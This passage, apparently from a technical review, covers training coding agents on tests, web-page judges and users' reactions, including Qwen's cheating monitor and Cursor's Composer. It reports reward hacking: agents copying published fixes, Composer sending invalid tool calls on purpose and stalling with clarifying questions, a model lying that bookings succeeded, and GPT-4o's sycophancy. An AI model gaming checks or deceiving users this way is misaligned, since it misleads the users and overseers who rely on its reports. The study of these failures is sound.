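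The monitor checks the agent's commands, network requests, file edits and final patch against a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening the original pull request. A match triggers a penalty. After each stage of training, another agent examines recent attempts for new kinds of cheating and adds them to the list.

The Qwen Team called a pass "clean" if the monitor found nothing suspicious. The table compares models trained without and with the monitor:

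| Benchmark | Clean passes: without, with monitor | Flagged passes: without, with monitor | All passes: without, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5%, 65.0% | 41.4%, 0.7% | 77.8%, 65.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7%, 66.3% | 23.8%, 0.8% | 74.5%, 67.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 33.4%, 50.3% | 20.6%, 0.1% | 54.0%, 50.4% |
| Average | 40.22%, 60.53% | 28.57%, 0.56% | 68.8%, 61.1% |

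Without the monitor, the overall pass rate could stay high late in training while the rate of clean passes fell sharply. A developer who watched only the test results would have missed the drop.

The same monitor set the penalty and determined which passes counted as clean, so these figures do not prove that cheating nearly disappeared. A model that learned to cheat in ways the monitor does not recognise would get the same result. Total passes fell by 7.7 points, which suggests that the model gave up some shortcuts and then failed those tasks. The 20.3-point rise in clean passes could reflect honest solutions, undetected cheating or both. Honest solutions are plausible, because the models studied by Cursor and by Ludwig and colleagues could solve most tasks without the shortcuts they had been using.

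The rate of clean passes without the monitor may also be too low. An agent can open a suspicious page, learn nothing useful from it and then solve the task itself, and the pass would still be flagged. Researchers could resolve these questions by rerunning both models in an environment with no answers to find and having people read a sample of the attempts that the monitor marked clean.

The monitor is meant to detect patches that pass the tests through cheating, including both incorrect patches and correct ones copied from the published fix. It is not meant to detect honest mistakes that the tests miss, and it cannot overturn the tests' rejection of a correct patch. The tests and the monitor measured the outcome, and no human independently judged the patches.

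### Judges that operate a web page

Tests are less useful for judging a web page because the request may concern its appearance as well as its behaviour. The Qwen Team first tried judges that used screenshots and source code to score the page against a rubric. The rubrics averaged about 26 items per task, covering functions, content, layout and visual quality.

These judges ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, with correlations of 0.81 for one judge and 0.91 for another. When comparing two pages, the first judge agreed with people only 40% to 41% of the time, and the second only 34% to 36%. Ties may account for some of the disagreements, but the judge that ranked the models better was worse at comparing pages. Good average rankings are not enough for training, because training depends on comparing individual attempts.

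When the Qwen Team used judges of this kind as the reward in reinforcement learning, the model wrote ever longer styling and program code, which raised its score. The team then built a judge that tests the page in a real browser. A language model plans a series of actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form, and a program carries them out. A judge model then scores the recording and the source code against the rubric. With this judge, code length stayed stable and the model scored higher on test tasks. Recorded behaviour is probably harder to fake, because a longer program does not make a broken button work. But the source code still counts towards the score, and a model might learn to exploit whatever the planned actions don't test.

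The experiment concerns false positives from the static judges, which rewarded length that did not improve the page. It used no test suite, so it cannot show whether such a judge would correct errors in tests.

In a related experiment, the Qwen Team had an unfinished version of Qwen3.7-Plus make four attempts at each task, used the interactive judge to pick the best, and fine-tuned the model on those. Its score on a human-graded benchmark rose from 78 to 84. This is more direct evidence of better work than a rise in a test score, but the comparison is with the model before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning on attempts chosen at random or by a static judge might have produced some of the same gain.

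## Training on users' approval

The second judge can also be the user who asked for the code. Users react to an agent's work even unprompted, and they know what they wanted, including requirements they never wrote down. But they seldom say whether they approve, so a developer who wants to train on their approval has to infer it from what they do next.

### Inferring a verdict from use

The simplest signal of approval is a keypress. Cursor's Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version. That version counts a suggestion as rejected if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. This rule favours code that looks right at a glance, because a suggestion that takes longer than ten seconds to check counts as rejected.

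Agents that change whole files need other signals. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe two that Cursor uses to compare versions of the software around its agent. One is the "Keep Rate", the share of the agent's changes that remain in the user's code after a fixed time. The other is a language model's judgment of the user's next message. If the user pastes an error report, the agent has probably failed, but Heule and Katz take moving on to the next feature as a strong sign of success.

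When a user moves on without comment, that may be only weak evidence that the code is correct. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used a language model to find failures in 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 79% of the failed conversations, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Many of those users had sent one message and left, but the figure was still 50% in longer conversations. These were general chats with old models, and programmers may complain more readily because broken code holds up their work.

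### How Qwen labelled engineers' reactions

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team also trained a model on 125,528 sessions in which senior engineers at the company used a coding assistant for their daily work. A language model labelled each of the engineers' messages as a positive, negative or neutral verdict on the assistant's previous response. "Revert it" is negative, and so is rephrasing a request, which implies the assistant misunderstood it. A request that builds on the assistant's output is positive. An unrelated new task is neutral, even if the message begins with "Okay".

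Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of the rounds were neutral, 20.0% were negative (roughly 82,000 complaints) and 3.5% were positive (roughly 14,000 approvals). In 56.6% of the complaints, the assistant had understood the request but carried it out badly, and in 21.1% it had misunderstood the request.

The share of complaints depends on who the users are and how researchers define a complaint. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. In the sessions with Claude Code, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. Part of the difference may come from the Qwen Team's instruction to choose "neutral" when in doubt.

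A separate label recorded whether the user's verdict was fair. In one of the Qwen Team's examples, the assistant writes a function that never stops calling itself. The user looks only at the first line and replies, "Looks fine, let's continue to the next step." The verdict is positive but unfair, and the labelling instructions say not to use such cases as good examples. In another example, the user blames the assistant for failing to read a file that a different program had locked.

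The labelling model classified 98.9% of users' verdicts as reasonable. This is weak evidence that the users were right, because the model was given only the text of the conversation and summaries of the assistant's actions. It could not run the code, so it would probably have missed many of the bugs that the users missed.

### Steering a model away from disliked work

The Qwen Team's method extends Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single outputs marked good or bad and so doesn't need two competing answers to the same request. It works as follows:

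1. Divide each session into spans. A span is everything the agent wrote in response to one request, and its label comes from the user's reaction.
2. For each liked or disliked span, measure how much more likely the model has become to write it since training began. If π is the model in training and π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model, this is the sum over the span's tokens: r = Σ (log π − log π₀).
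3. Subtract a running average of r over recent spans, z, to get a = r − z.
4. Calculate a loss, a number that training tries to reduce. Apart from a constant weight, it is −σ(βa) for a liked span and −σ(−βa) for a disliked one. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the model responds.
5. Train on neutral spans by ordinary imitation.

Reducing the loss makes liked spans more likely and disliked spans less likely. This pressure weakens as the model changes. With the best setting, β = 0.01, the pressure on a disliked span is less than a fifth as strong at *a* = −300 as at *a* = 0.

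The Qwen Team compared this method with ordinary fine-tuning, which imitates every span equally, and with versions that gave disliked spans less weight. The scores are averages over SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual.

| Treatment of disliked spans | Average score |
|---|---|
| Imitate fully (ordinary fine-tuning) | 41.8% |
| Imitate at 0.8 weight | 44.4% |
| Imitate at 0.5 weight | 35.1% |
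| Discard | 37.2% |
| Make less likely (span-level method) | 47.8% |

Discarding disliked spans, or halving their weight, did worse than treating them like all the others. A likely reason is that a disliked response still contains useful work. An agent may read the right files, run sensible commands and then make one mistake, and a model that isn't trained on the response can't learn from the good steps. But this doesn't explain why halving the spans' weight did worse than discarding them, so some of the variation may be noise.

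The span-level method scored 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. On Aone-bench, an internal software engineering benchmark, it scored 28.1%, compared with 14.8%. On OctoBench, which measures how well agents follow standing instructions, it scored 67.4%, only slightly above the 0.8 weighting at 67.0%. The method was also sensitive to its settings. Doubling β to 0.02 reduced its three-benchmark average to 43.8%, below the average for the 0.8 weighting. The Qwen Team reported the best saved version of each model, which may overstate the performance of the method that needed the most tuning.

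The SWE-bench scores come from hidden tests, so these gains again show that the model learned to pass tests, but not whether it learned anything from users' reactions that tests miss. The closest evidence comes from a language model that scored the agents' conduct on tasks they failed to solve. It rated the model trained with the span-level method 34.5% higher for efficiency and 26.5% higher for communication. A more direct experiment would give both models back to the engineers, without saying which was which, and compare how many complaints each received.

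Blaming a whole span can also penalize tokens the user didn't object to. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) instead uses the model to identify which parts of its answer the user objected to. The method shows the model the user's follow-up message and recalculates the probability of each token in the original answer. Training then discourages tokens that became less likely and encourages those that became more likely. If a user asked for only "yes" or "no" and complains about a full sentence, training discourages the extra words.

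The training used general chats rather than coding sessions. On a set of hard prompts that includes maths and coding, an 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 14.0 to 15.5, while a 4-billion-parameter model's fell from 9.0 to 7.8. The method also depends on the user's reply containing something worth learning. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that a reply may justify a change that applies only under certain conditions, or no lasting change at all. For example, a request to use a particular login system may apply only to that project.

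### Cursor's training on accepted suggestions

Cursor has trained models on the reactions of its customers. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward for Tab: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If *p* is the chance that the user accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

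0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size. Otherwise, a model could raise its acceptance rate by offering one safe line at a time, since the first line of a suggestion is more likely to be right than the whole.

Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect users' decisions for the next round. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the improvement seems to have come mostly from making fewer unwanted suggestions.

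### How Composer gamed its users' verdicts

Cursor later applied a similar approach to Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, checks it on benchmarks and releases it, as often as every five hours. In a comparison run on live users, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Both measures resemble the reactions that Composer was trained on, so they aren't an independent check on the quality of its code.

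Composer also found two ways to avoid bad verdicts. One took advantage of Cursor's practice of discarding any example in which the agent issued an invalid command to one of its tools. On tasks where it was likely to fail, Composer learned to issue an invalid command on purpose, so the failure never counted. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as negative examples. Filters in other training runs had the same weakness.

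The second case was less obvious. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could not be penalized for code it hadn't written. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Each question could look reasonable, because a good agent asks when a request is ambiguous. Cursor noticed the habit through its monitoring and changed the reward. Otherwise, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply.

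### Faults that users do not see in time

According to Jackson and colleagues, most interactions with Composer are short enough that users respond within an hour of an edit. Many faults take longer to appear.

Suppose a user asks for a script to import 10,000 customer records, and 50 of them contain malformed dates. One version of the script stops at the first bad date and displays an error. The user pastes the error into the chat, which both Cursor and the Qwen Team would count as a failure. Another version skips the bad records without a warning. The user sees the script finish and moves on, which Cursor would count as a success and the Qwen Team as neutral. A reward based on either reading favours the second script, although it leaves out 50 customer records and the user may not find out for weeks. None of these AI developers reports such a case, but in the study by Tufano and colleagues,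 developers blamed AI for weak error handling far more often in committed code than in conversations.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what a model learns when users can't see a failure. The researchers used KTO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the user asked the model to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that only the model could see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

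Williams and colleagues then had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lying stopped, but the model began talking users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Composer's clarifying questions served a similar purpose, since both models avoided a bad verdict by not attempting the task.

A coding agent could lie in the same way by claiming to have run tests that it never ran. But Williams and colleagues' conversations lasted only two exchanges, so the simulated users never reached the airport, where they would have discovered the lie. A programmer often runs the code within minutes and may expose the lie in the next message. The result therefore applies best to claims that users don't check and to faults that appear after the session has ended.

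In another setting, which resembled therapy, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful advice. The model learned to recognise those users and gave harmful advice only to them, so its average behaviour looked normal. A coding agent might likewise learn which users read its code, since a request often reveals how much the writer knows about programming. This is conjecture, because none of the simulated users asked for code.

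In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check, but it did not isolate the effect of the ratings.

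Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the benchmark results were good and a small group of users liked the model, so OpenAI went ahead. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

Flattery is less useful to a coding agent, because praise won't make a broken program run. OpenAI's testing of the update is more relevant, because a trial that measures users' approval can't show whether a model does better work or has only become better at winning approval. Cursor's trial of Composer has this weakness, although Cursor also runs benchmarks before each release, as OpenAI did.

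### The reply that users judge by results

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make it harder for a model to game its reward. A model that cheats on a benchmark gets a higher score, but people trying to get something done are "less forgiving". The researchers treat each attempt at gaming as a bug report that helps them improve the reward. The Qwen Team likewise considers users' verdicts relatively robust because they depend on whether the code is useful.

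The complaints in the Qwen Team's data support this. Engineers wrote that a page still lacked its delete button, or pasted the error they got when they ran the code. Such complaints are specific, and a developer can often reproduce the problem. Users also seem to notice things that benchmarks don't. According to Anthropic's promotional article *Working at the frontier*, Cursor's evaluation team found that public benchmark scores no longer matched how developers received new models.

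But the argument applies to faults that get in the user's way. Composer's habit of asking questions raised its reward while users were judging it, and Cursor caught the habit by tracking how often the agent edited code. Security flaws are even less likely to bother anyone during a session. Baumann and colleagues compared sessions in which the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code with sessions in which the user and the agent shared the work:

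| | Agent wrote nearly everything | Shared work |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's code that survived into commits | 65.0% | 55.9% |
| Security warnings introduced, per 1,000 lines | 0.47 | 0.15 |

Users kept more of the agent's code in the sessions that introduced about three times as many warnings. The two groups may have had different projects and skills, and an automated scanner produced the warnings, so the comparison doesn't prove that less scrutiny caused the flaws. Baumann and colleagues say that the higher survival rate could reflect either better code or less careful users, and both would count as success under a reward based on survival.

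Jackson and colleagues expect the signal to improve as agents take on longer tasks, because users will then judge a complete result instead of a single edit. Developers could also wait longer before deciding whether an edit was good, and count later bug fixes against it. But waiting conflicts with Cursor's training method, which works best when users are reacting to the version of the model currently in training. With a new version every five hours, a fault found after three weeks would belong to a model about 100 versions old.
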